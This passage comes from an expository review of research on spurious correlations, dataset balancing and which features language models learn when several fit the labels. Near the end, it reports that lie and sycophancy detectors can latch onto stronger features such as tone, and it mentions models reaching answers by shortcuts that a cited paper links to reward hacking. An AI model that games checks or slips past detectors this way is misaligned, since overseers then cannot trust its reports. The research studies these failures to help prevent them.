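If the distinction is right, making a model ignore a feature should do little harm if the feature is irrelevant but a lot if it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI, another large inference dataset, mostly with the language model RoBERTa-large. As an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses and arranged for 90 percent of these examples to be neutral. Their main necessary feature was word overlap, which often goes with entailment.

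One experiment repeatedly found and deleted the directions in a network's internal representation that reveal a feature. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply on the examples that overlap makes difficult, those with high overlap but no entailment. Removing information about exclamation marks in the same way had little effect on accuracy. For negation, accuracy fell less at first and then dropped suddenly.

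In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. A model trained only on examples with "!!" did about equally well on examples without it. But a model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs with high and low overlap require different knowledge. A pair with high overlap may require only knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same, while a pair with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. This test is harsher than most developers would face, because ordinary balancing keeps both groups in the training set. Joshi and colleagues agree that balancing generally helps.

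They also made artificial data to separate features that correlate with the answer from features needed to determine it. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers. In one task, the answer was "yes" if the first two numbers were the same, and the presence of a 2 was only correlated with the answer. In the other task, the presence of a 2 reversed the answer. As the researchers weakened the correlation, the 2 became harder to detect inside networks trained on the first task. In networks trained on the second task, it remained easy to detect even when the correlation was zero. These networks had to use a feature that did not help predict the label on its own, like the verb in the last row of Eisenstein's table.

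The results on real text are less clear. Joshi and colleagues measured how much a network's representation helps compress a record of which examples have the feature. Greater compression means the feature is easier to detect.

| Training method | Exclamation marks | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Dropping examples to balance the data | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
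| Group-DRO | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Product-of-Expert | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased Focal Loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The last three methods give more weight, in different ways, to examples where the cue misleads. As predicted, none of the four corrections made the necessary features harder to detect. But only two made the exclamation marks much harder to detect, and even then a simple classifier could find them at least 97.7 percent of the time.

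Necessary features also complicate testing. Changing a feature to see whether the prediction changes is a good test only if the feature is irrelevant. When a feature is necessary, the prediction should change, so testers instead keep the feature and change something else in the text to change the label. Joshi and colleagues compared two such tests for word overlap. One was HANS, a collection of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, and the other consisted of MNLI pairs with more than 80 percent overlap.

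| Model and test | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% |
| BERT-base, MNLI pairs | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI pairs | 97.1% | 93.6% |

BERT-base appears to rely on word overlap much less on the MNLI pairs than on HANS, where it predicts "entailment" almost whenever the words match. Some of its HANS errors may come from unfamiliar grammar and not from reliance on overlap, because HANS contains many passives and phrases such as "probably the artists" that are rare in MNLI.

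Researchers still use the two concepts. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies them to the explanations that current language models give for their decisions. It ranks the three features cited in each explanation twice, once by how often altering a feature changed the decision and once by how often keeping it preserved the decision. The two rankings do not always agree, so which feature mattered most can depend on the ranking used, even for one model.

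### The case for a test that needs no causal model

Joshi and colleagues overstate Gardner and colleagues' position when they interpret it as an objection to any reliance on a single feature. In the four short reviews, "not" is marginally uninformative, meaning that it does not help predict the label by itself, yet a program has to take it into account every time. To solve a competency problem, a program does not have to ignore any word, but it must do more than add up the evidence from each word separately.

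The best reply to Eisenstein is that Gardner and colleagues were describing a test of competence. On a benchmark with the proportions in the first row of Eisenstein's table, a program that uses only adjectives scores 90 percent while ignoring negation. With the proportions in the last row, it scores 50 percent, as does any other program that uses only one word. Benchmark builders can establish this by counting, without a theory of which words affect sentiment.

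Nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, say that researchers cannot in general expect to have full causal models of text, and Eisenstein agrees. Even one change can be hard to define. Turning an American text into a British one obviously means changing "colors" to "colours", but Feder and colleagues ask whether "Congress" should become "Parliament". They also point out that it would be hard to turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving "everything else" the same.

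This is a strong argument for balanced benchmarks, but not for the claim that every single-word correlation is spurious. Balance also doesn't make a benchmark a test of sentiment. Suppose a label records whether a review contains exactly one of "pizza" and "isn't". If foods and verbs are mixed evenly, no single word predicts this label, so it meets the definition of a competency problem. The label is useless, but only someone who knows what the benchmark is for could reject it.

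Most researchers have adopted neither side's definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 defined them in causal terms. More common objections were that a correlation would not hold on new data (44 percent of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36 percent), could do harm (28 percent) or was not one a person would use (18 percent), and some papers gave more than one. They conclude that whether a correlation counts as spurious is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users expect.

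*UNMASK* uses a language model to make this judgment from a description of the task, then tests whether a classifier relies on the patterns the model proposes. It rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, then measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. On MNLI, removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by about 8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava, who built the system, treat negation as a shortcut because they regard it as logically independent of the inference relation.

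This need not contradict the finding that negation is necessary, because the two experiments changed different things. Joshi and colleagues replaced "not" with another word that fitted, which usually altered the meaning. *UNMASK* looks for a rewording with the same meaning, such as "He stayed" for "He did not leave". The word "not" can therefore be necessary when the other words stay fixed, even if a rewording could remove it and keep the meaning. The definition of counterfactual invariance does not specify whether "the rest of the input" means the other words or the meaning.

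For film reviews, *UNMASK* supports Eisenstein's view of "amazing". In a sample of IMDb reviews, 83 percent of those containing "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" were positive, a correlation that Gardner and colleagues would count as an artifact. But when the system removed groups of sentiment words while preserving the overall sentiment, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected this, because such words are part of what the task measures. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews average more than 200 words and BERT could have relied on other words of praise.

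Their results for toxic online comments are harder to reconcile with that explanation. The system listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" among the shortcuts, and edits that removed them, sometimes along with other suspected shortcuts, lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. Yet insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "amazing" is part of what makes a review positive. The system treated the two cases differently because BERT's predictions changed in one and not in the other. This difference in BERT's behavior doesn't settle whether "idiot" is a legitimate sign of a toxic comment.

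## The objection that balancing words removes knowledge the task needs

Eisenstein rejected the premise that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, start from that premise and argue that if single words are spurious cues, combinations of words are too, and that a dataset without any such cues would leave a model nothing to learn. They also argue that many of these correlations are knowledge that readers need.

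### Three meanings of "spurious"

Schwartz and Stanovsky find that language researchers use "spurious correlation" in three senses. In the "ingenuine" sense, a word correlates with a label for no apparent reason, as "cat" and "sleeping" do with contradiction in SNLI. People can disagree about which correlations qualify, since some would say that "not" predicts contradiction for a good reason. In the "ungeneralizable" sense, a correlation is spurious if it fails in new contexts, but someone still has to decide how much failure is too much. The "every-word" sense, from Gardner and colleagues, needs no such judgment because it counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. This includes the link between "amazing" and praise, although it has an obvious reason and usually holds.

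### From single words to combinations

Gardner and colleagues distrust single words because context can change what a word contributes. Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that context can also change what a phrase contributes. Their example has four two-word reviews for training and two more reviews for testing. The table shows the labels that three rules would give.

| Review | Correct label | Memorized word pairs | English meanings | Reversed meanings |
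|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good (training) | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| very bad (training) | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| not good (training) | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| not bad (training) | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| not very good (test) | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| good (test) | positive | a guess | positive | negative |

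Each word appears once in a positive training review and once in a negative one, so the training set is balanced for single words. A model can still get all four labels right by memorizing pairs of neighboring words. It then marks "not very good" as positive, because the review contains "very good", and it can only guess the label for "good".

Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that a model could also fit the training set by learning the correct meanings. However, the meanings in the last column, which they do not discuss, fit the four labels equally well. In that column, "good" is criticism, "bad" is praise, "very" reverses the next word and "not" changes nothing. These meanings combine as systematically as the English ones, but they get both test reviews wrong. To reject them, a learner needs another example, such as "good" labeled positive, or some knowledge of English from elsewhere.

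The same reasoning applies to longer phrases such as "worst day ever". A program that doesn't detect sarcasm can misread an entire text even if it interprets the literal meaning correctly, so no phrase is long enough to be reliable in every context.

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) examined what happens to word pairs when researchers balance thousands of single words at once. They weighted the training examples to even out the labels for words that occurred at least 100 times. This worked for three of four datasets: SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions are duplicates). They then checked 200 randomly chosen word pairs in each.

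| Dataset | Average imbalance of words, before and after | Average imbalance of word pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 → 4.0 points | 5.9 → 12.2 points |
| QNLI | 4.2 → 1.2 points | 13.4 → 17.3 points |
| QQP | 15.4 → 4.7 points | 21.5 → 22.4 points |

In all three, the words became more balanced and the word pairs became less balanced. The word "nobody" suggests why. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 examples with "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. To balance the word by weighting alone, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as each of the contradictions. Any word pair that happened to occur in those 13 examples would then look like strong evidence for their labels.

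Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still did better when words appeared with their usual labels than when they didn't. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models recovered the bias in single words from pairs of words. They also mention that examples with unusual labels are less varied and may be of lower quality, which could make them harder even for an unbiased model. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On QNLI, the models fine-tuned from RoBERTa showed no clear bias after reweighting.

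### When balancing leaves nothing to learn

If balancing single words is not enough, dataset builders could also balance pairs of words, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this can go too far. Their example is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. The left half of the table is already balanced for single digits. To balance the pairs, they add the right half, which repeats each input with a star in front and the opposite label.

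| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

They conclude that the enlarged table contains no information, so no model could learn the function from it. That is true if the model can't see the star, because every pair of digits then appears once with each label. But if the model can see the star, the table follows a simple rule called three-way parity. The label is 1 when an odd number of these are true: the first digit is 1, the second digit is 1, and there is a star. Knowing any two of these facts leaves both labels equally likely, but knowing all three determines the label. A model that can use all three together could learn the whole table, including XOR for inputs without a star.

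Their general argument is sound, but the table doesn't illustrate it. If the longest text in a dataset has n words and every combination of up to n words is uninformative, then even complete texts don't help predict their labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky assume that nobody adds longer texts. Adding the star breaks this assumption because it lengthens the inputs from two symbols to three, so the triples are still informative after the pairs are balanced.

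Balancing therefore removes all the signal only when it reaches complete texts. In principle, builders could balance a dataset of 50-word reviews for word pairs and triples and still leave plenty of signal for a model to learn. In practice, a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs and 3.7 trillion possible triples, while SNLI has about 550,000 training examples. Most triples never occur, so builders can't balance them and models can't learn from them.

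Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a "sweet spot" with no spurious correlations but enough signal to learn from. There can't be one if every informative combination of words counts as spurious, because any remaining signal must lie in some combination. A more useful definition would have to specify which combinations a program may use, and counting can't determine that. A memorizing program exploits the link between "not good" and the negative label, but every English speaker knows that link too. The program goes wrong when it fails to extend the link correctly to "not very good".

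### Filters against stronger models

Many dataset builders balance their data by adversarial filtering: they run a model on candidate examples and remove or rewrite those it solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race between such filters and larger models. On HellaSwag, a filtered test in which models choose a sensible ending for a short passage, the best early model scored 47 percent, and a later one reached 93 percent within about two years. The arms race has continued since those models became obsolete.

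Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered 11,990 multiple-choice items from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's four options without the question, in eight random orders, and dropped the items it answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20.4 percent on these without the questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3 percent. Most of the other models scored little higher than their bias toward certain answer positions would predict.

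The stronger models may have been using legal knowledge. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the law's wording. Someone who knows the civil code can recognize the correct phrase without reading the question. Ovcharov looked for signs that the models had memorized the published exam and found no evidence that this explained their scores. Recognizing real legal rules is part of the skill if the exam is meant to test knowledge of the law, but it is a shortcut if the exam is meant to test applying a rule to a question.

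HellaSwag's filter left cruder cues. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that removing the passage left about 68 percent of models' answers unchanged. An early GPT model had written the wrong endings, and 85 percent of the questions had at least one utterly implausible ending. The filter had selected endings that models of the time failed to reject, but later models could often reject them from their wording alone.

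Filtering works better against regularities peculiar to one dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". They removed 54 percent of the questions using hand-written filters. For a model trained on similar questions, the score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. Filtering therefore widened the gap between the two scores, whereas removing the same number of questions at random did not. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge with images, filtering did no better than random removal. GPT-4o could answer 52.3 percent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, apparently mostly from general knowledge. Benchmark builders still filter against particular models. *HeurekaBench*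 (2026), for example, discarded multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly.

### Default readings as part of understanding

Schwartz and Stanovsky would not want perfect balancing even if it were possible. They cite an estimate that texts state only 12 percent of the information they convey, so readers must supply the rest. When they wrote, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. The answer changes to Donald Trump if the context is 2019, and to Josiah Bartlet if it is the first season of *The West Wing*. A competent reader assumes the most likely context and changes the answer if the text suggests a different one.

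Balancing can also remove common-sense knowledge. People are usually happy to receive a gift, though someone who wanted a different one might be disappointed. If a dataset contained as many disappointed recipients as happy ones, a model trained only on it would not learn to predict happiness when the text doesn't mention a reaction. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this would remove some of the knowledge needed to understand language. The same argument can be made for keeping the correlation between "amazing" and praise.

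They acknowledge that defaults can mislead. For example, many people assume that Istanbul is Turkey's capital because a country's largest city is often its capital. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as those linking jobs with gender, which they want to discourage models from using as defaults. Balancing out a bare fact need not remove it in a specified context, since a model could still learn who was president in 2022. The argument is strongest when the context is missing, because a default is then often the best available guess.

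### Balancing the test but not the training data

A defender of competency problems can accept much of this and still want balanced tests, because Schwartz and Stanovsky's conclusion is mainly about training sets. Gardner and colleagues wanted balanced data "to evaluate systems and (presumably) to train them", and also suggested collecting training and test data by different processes. A model could learn from ordinary reviews that "amazing" usually signals praise, then be tested on a set where half of the reviews with "amazing" are negative. To do well, it would have to use the context to tell when the word doesn't signal praise.

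A balanced test has to supply context that changes the right answer, such as a year or a fictional setting. If its makers balanced the question about the president without adding context, they would have to mark the sensible answer wrong some of the time. Even with context added, they would still need a separate test of whether a model uses the default answer when the context gives no reason to depart from it.

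Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that subtle biases survive in balanced training sets, where researchers can't easily see how models handle them. They therefore train models on examples that follow a dataset's usual patterns and test them on examples that don't. In one version, they grouped similar examples and counted those whose label was in the minority in their group as exceptions. On QQP, removing the exceptions from the training data lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on exceptions from 73.5 to 31.3 percent, while its accuracy on the ordinary test fell only from 92.0 to 88.3 percent.

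Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so the model was evidently following patterns that pointed to the wrong answer. But a test made only of exceptions is not balanced either, because models lose points for relying on sensible defaults as well as on artifacts. Across four datasets, restoring a fifth of the exceptions to the training data closed roughly half of the gap.

### What happened to the proposed alternatives

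Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended training models on richer contexts, such as negation, sarcasm, humor and metaphor, instead of doing more balancing. A model that has seen "amazing" only in praise should still understand "not amazing". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that García-Ferrero and colleagues tried this in 2023 with about 400,000 sentences designed to test negation, and that training on them helped but did not fully solve the problem.

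Negation still causes errors in much newer models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases. For example, they answered "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" These models have the default answer but often fail to override it. *Not What You Meant* (2026) describes a difficulty that arises because "not" can have several meanings in formal logic. When the instructions didn't specify one, two leading models defaulted to the same interpretation and agreed on all 120 problems.

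Schwartz and Stanovsky also wanted models to abstain or ask the user when the context is insufficient. The sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" could express pleasure or disappointment, but when they gave it to a version of RoBERTa-large trained on film reviews, the model labeled it "positive" with 99.99 percent confidence. They argued that a model that must always choose a label has "nothing to lose" by guessing, which encourages it to use spurious cues.

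Researchers have since developed ways to train models to abstain or ask for clarification, and *EARS* (2026) describes several, but progress has been uneven. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench* and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining, while training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions that lacked necessary information. Reinforcement learning raised the rate, but models still often detected that something was missing and answered anyway. Models also still have an incentive to guess, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found only one evaluation on popular leaderboards that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

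The recommendation that has fared best is to stop training models on a large labeled dataset for every task. Schwartz and Stanovsky proposed giving a pretrained model only an instruction (zero-shot use) or a few examples (few-shot use), and building larger test sets instead. This is now common practice, and Brown and colleagues note that most benchmarks for models that handle both images and text have no training set from which a model could learn artifacts.

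Schwartz and Stanovsky warned that models could still pick up spurious correlations during pretraining. Other shortcuts don't depend on correlations between words and labels. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines how eleven models solved difficult science and mathematics problems under a neutral prompt. According to the summary in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), models sometimes reached the right answer by trying possibilities, or by starting from an answer and checking it, instead of using the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Weaker models did this more often.

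## Which feature models learn when two fit the labels equally well

When developers give a pretrained model only an instruction or a few examples, which feature it uses depends largely on the preferences it acquired in pretraining. If these preferences usually matched what people intend, ambiguous examples would cause few problems in practice. Researchers can measure a preference with a grid like the one for colored shapes. They train or prompt a model with examples from two diagonally opposite cells, then test it on the other two.

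### Early experiments with ambiguous text

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more pretraining makes a language model prefer grammatical rules to rules about the surface of a sentence. They paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 had a main verb in the "-ing" form and "the" somewhere before "a", while the sentences labeled 0 had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties, so the model's answer showed which one it was using.

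They tested 13 versions of RoBERTa. They trained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion words. They first checked whether the models could learn each feature when no other feature fit the labels. Nearly all could, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features.

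When both features fit the labels, however, the twelve models trained on less data mostly used the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base consistently leaned toward the grammatical feature, and even it used the surface feature much of the time. A model can therefore learn to recognize a feature long before it tends to use it.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few training sentences with sentences where the two features disagreed, and labeled these by the grammatical rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer such sentences to switch to the grammatical rule.

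| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating sentences at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already partway through the switch at 0% |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1 percent is only 10 sentences. The averages hide large differences between features. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length even without any disambiguating sentences, but they strongly preferred capitalization to grammar. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports results on the same tasks for newer models trained on small amounts of text. Most still preferred surface features, but a few designs, such as ELC-BERT, preferred grammar much more strongly in some tasks, so the amount of text is not the only factor.

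In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put the ambiguous examples in a prompt instead of training on them. They used two versions of GPT-3: Davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, half labeled 1 and half labeled 0. In one task, positive film reviews were labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labeled 0. The 1,200 test examples included positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews.

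Davinci and text-davinci-002 both strongly tended to use sentiment rather than alternatives such as topic, length and punctuation. On natural language inference and yes-or-no questions about a passage, Davinci tended to use superficial features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the entailment relation or the correct answer. This may be because instruction training had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. When the labels fit both a comment's toxicity and another feature, such as the religion it mentioned, neither model showed a clear tendency to use one over the other.

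Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the alternative feature. By default, text-davinci-002 followed it on 30.5 percent of test examples, averaged over all tasks. An instruction to use it raised this to 54.7 percent. Replacing eight of the 16 examples with ones that ruled out the other feature raised it only to 51.6 percent. The effect of instructions depended on the feature. In the inference task, an instruction to sort by whether a text was a government document or fiction raised the figure from 28.7 to 70.7 percent, but one to sort by word overlap lowered it from 39.2 to 35.4 percent.

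Preferences can also depend on how researchers present an example. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested color against shape, as in the earlier grid, and found that the models' preferences differed between pictures of the objects and written descriptions. In the descriptions, the models favored whichever feature came first, although the order of the adjectives doesn't change the object.

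### Ranking 37 features

Each of these experiments covered only a few features. A study from August 2026 compared 37 features of text, including language, hedging, emotional tone, lying and the presence of the planted word "walnut". The researchers could build the full grid for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. Each of those pairs gave two contests, because the features can go together in either direction. For language and code, one training set consisted of Spanish code and English prose, and the other of English code and Spanish prose. The researchers ran the resulting 1,326 contests mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

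Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so topic could not predict the label. The model learned to answer X for one class and Y for the other, without any description of what the letters meant. After training on Spanish code and English prose, it classified Spanish prose and English code by language.

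The researchers used two kinds of training. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal settings until it gives the right answers. A linear probe leaves those settings unchanged and learns a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a passage. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

To measure the margin of victory, the researchers calculated how strongly the classifier favored one feature's answer over the other's in the two crossed cells. They expressed this as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1. They then gave each feature a single strength score s, chosen so that

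margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B).

The scores work much like chess ratings. If language is 5 points stronger than a second feature, and the second is 4 points stronger than a third, language should beat the third by about 9. The researchers tested the scores by leaving out one pair at a time, calculating the scores from the remaining pairs, and predicting the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
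|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs with the winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Variation in held-out margins explained | 74% | 85% |
| Cases where A beat B, B beat C and A also beat C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The strongest features included language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, references to being an AI, and sycophancy, which here meant going along with a user's false claim. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, a crossed passage explained in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. Every sentence was false, but the classifier went by the tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. If the lies in a lie detector's training set all happened to be unemotional, the developers might get a detector of unemotional writing.

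The rankings were similar in four other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, harmful advice became much more competitive under fine-tuning, while lying and sycophancy gained less. The preferences also affected how the model wrote. When it was trained to write cheerfully for one class and gloomily for the other, for example, its style followed the feature that had won in classification, at least for pairs with a clear winner.

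A single score per feature couldn't explain every result. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on texts that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, it learned to sort by mood. When they paired confident with sad and hedged with happy instead, it learned to sort by confidence. They could not find out what determines when such reversals happen. Results were also unstable when two features were nearly tied. In about 40 percent of those fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same answer to almost every passage, and training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature it learned.

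### Why one feature beats another

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that a passage's average activations are

b + Au + Bv,

where b is a baseline, A and B are each +1 or −1 depending on which value of each feature the passage has, and u and v are the changes that the two features make. In the training set, A and B always match, so the average activations of the two classes are b + u + v and b − u − v. A simple probe looks along the line between these averages, which has the direction u + v. In a crossed cell where A is +1 and B is −1, the position along this direction, measured from b, is

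(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The result is positive if u is longer than v, so the probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. Leetspeak alters words throughout a passage and greatly changes its average activations. The formula is only approximate for real passages, but it described the probe results well, even for odd features such as a planted string of random characters.

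The formula has no term for what the dataset's creators wanted. The lengths of u and v depend on the model and the passages, so they are the same whether someone collected Spanish code and English prose to detect code or to detect Spanish.

Fine-tuning was harder to explain, because many planted marks that barely changed the average activations were still strong features. Activations just before the model answered predicted the fine-tuning ranking better than averages over the passage did, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.63. The theories of simplicity discussed earlier would suggest that models learn the simpler rule. The study did not test this, but some of its results fit the idea, since a short program can detect leetspeak but detecting lies requires knowledge of the world.

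### Telling the model which feature to use

The researchers also tested whether naming the intended feature in the prompt changed which feature the model learned. For example, they told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. This moved fine-tuned models toward the named feature in a large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a feature pair and a named feature. It also usually helped when the model otherwise favored the other feature, which is the case that matters most to a developer. In the larger model, it worked even when the named feature was lying.

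The instruction hardly affected probes, even though the researchers put it before the passage so that the model could take it into account. The probes used the activations for the words of the passage, and the instruction barely changed those. A developer who trains a probe on ambiguous examples therefore can't count on an instruction to make the probe follow the intended feature.

Exaggerating the weaker feature also affected fine-tuning much more than probes. In one case, the researchers made every sentence in the deceptive passages an outrageous lie, and the margins moved toward lying. Across all the features they could exaggerate, doing so moved fine-tuning margins by about 3.7 on average and reversed 58 percent of the near-ties. It moved probe margins by only about 0.2 and reversed one contest out of 663.

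Adding a third cell of the grid to the training data, labeled according to the weaker feature, can also change which feature a model learns. When tested on the remaining fourth cell, most models labeled it according to the weaker feature too, but 31 percent did not. These failures occurred mostly where the strength gap between the two features was above about 12.7, and they largely involved lying and other safety-related features.

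A model that has learned all three cells but still gets the fourth wrong is following the equivalent of the "red or square" rule for the colored shapes. Ordinary training apparently produced such grue-like rules here because one feature was much stronger than the other.

People came up with the study's experiments, but AI systems did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, and they are about 80 percent confident in the overall story. They worry most about how they generated the passages. The successful predictions for held-out pairs make it unlikely that the ranking is noise, but they don't rule out a flaw in the passages. For example, if the AI-written lies had some unusual property, it could affect every contest that involved lying and every model that read those passages.

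### When truth competes with a more noticeable feature

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for getting a model to identify true statements in areas where people can't reliably check the answers. Their experiments also showed that another feature can be learned instead of truth. Some of the methods use no labels, including one that looks for a pattern in the activations that separates contradictory pairs of statements. For others, researchers train a probe on easy labeled statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and hope it also works on hard ones.

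In one experiment, Canavan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. They added a feature unrelated to correctness to one of the two solutions, picked at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation changed it by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2.

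Another experiment used political statements from a fact-checking website. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly every method's still did when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes. In news comments, the methods similarly tended to find toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

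Canavan and colleagues suggest that the winning features are more salient to the model, or stand out more. This is plausible, but they judge salience partly by which feature wins, so salience doesn't yet explain the result. The August study avoids this circularity by calculating a feature's strength from its other contests and using that strength to predict the outcome of a new one.

The two studies used "sycophancy" for different features, which may explain why it was one of the weakest features in the August study but the most disruptive of the three in the mathematics experiment. To recognize sycophancy in the August study, a classifier had to detect that the user was wrong, whereas in the mathematics experiment the prompt stated which solution the character agreed with. The strength of one kind of sycophancy may therefore reveal little about the strength of the other.

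The two studies also got different results when the prompt named the right feature, which helped fine-tuned models in the August study but often failed in Canavan and colleagues' study. Canavan and colleagues tested only prompting methods and probes, and the August study found that probes hardly respond to instructions, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Fine-tuning might or might not have done better in Canavan and colleagues' tests.

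### From narrow training to broad behavior

The competing rules can also differ in how broadly they apply. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, each of which asked for a species of bird and gave a name that was used in the 19th century but isn't today. Afterward, the model often behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. It said that the US has 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

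At least two rules fit all 208 examples equally well. One is to answer everything as if it were the 19th century, and the other is to do so only for questions about birds. Betley and colleagues suggest that which rule GPT-4.1 learned reflects its pretraining. Its pretraining data probably included many texts by 19th-century speakers, but none by someone who spoke that way only when naming birds.

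Like the grue-like rule for film reviews, the narrow rule makes an exception for one class of inputs. A preference against exceptions would help a developer whose film reviews are all in English. But a museum that wanted old names in its bird guide would intend the exception, and the same preference would lead the model away from it.

Betley and colleagues say they can explain this result only after the fact and have no general theory for predicting such effects. Intuitive predictions can also be wrong. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one version of a language model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers changed substantially, but the two sets of answers were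 usually similar and had no clear liberal or conservative lean.

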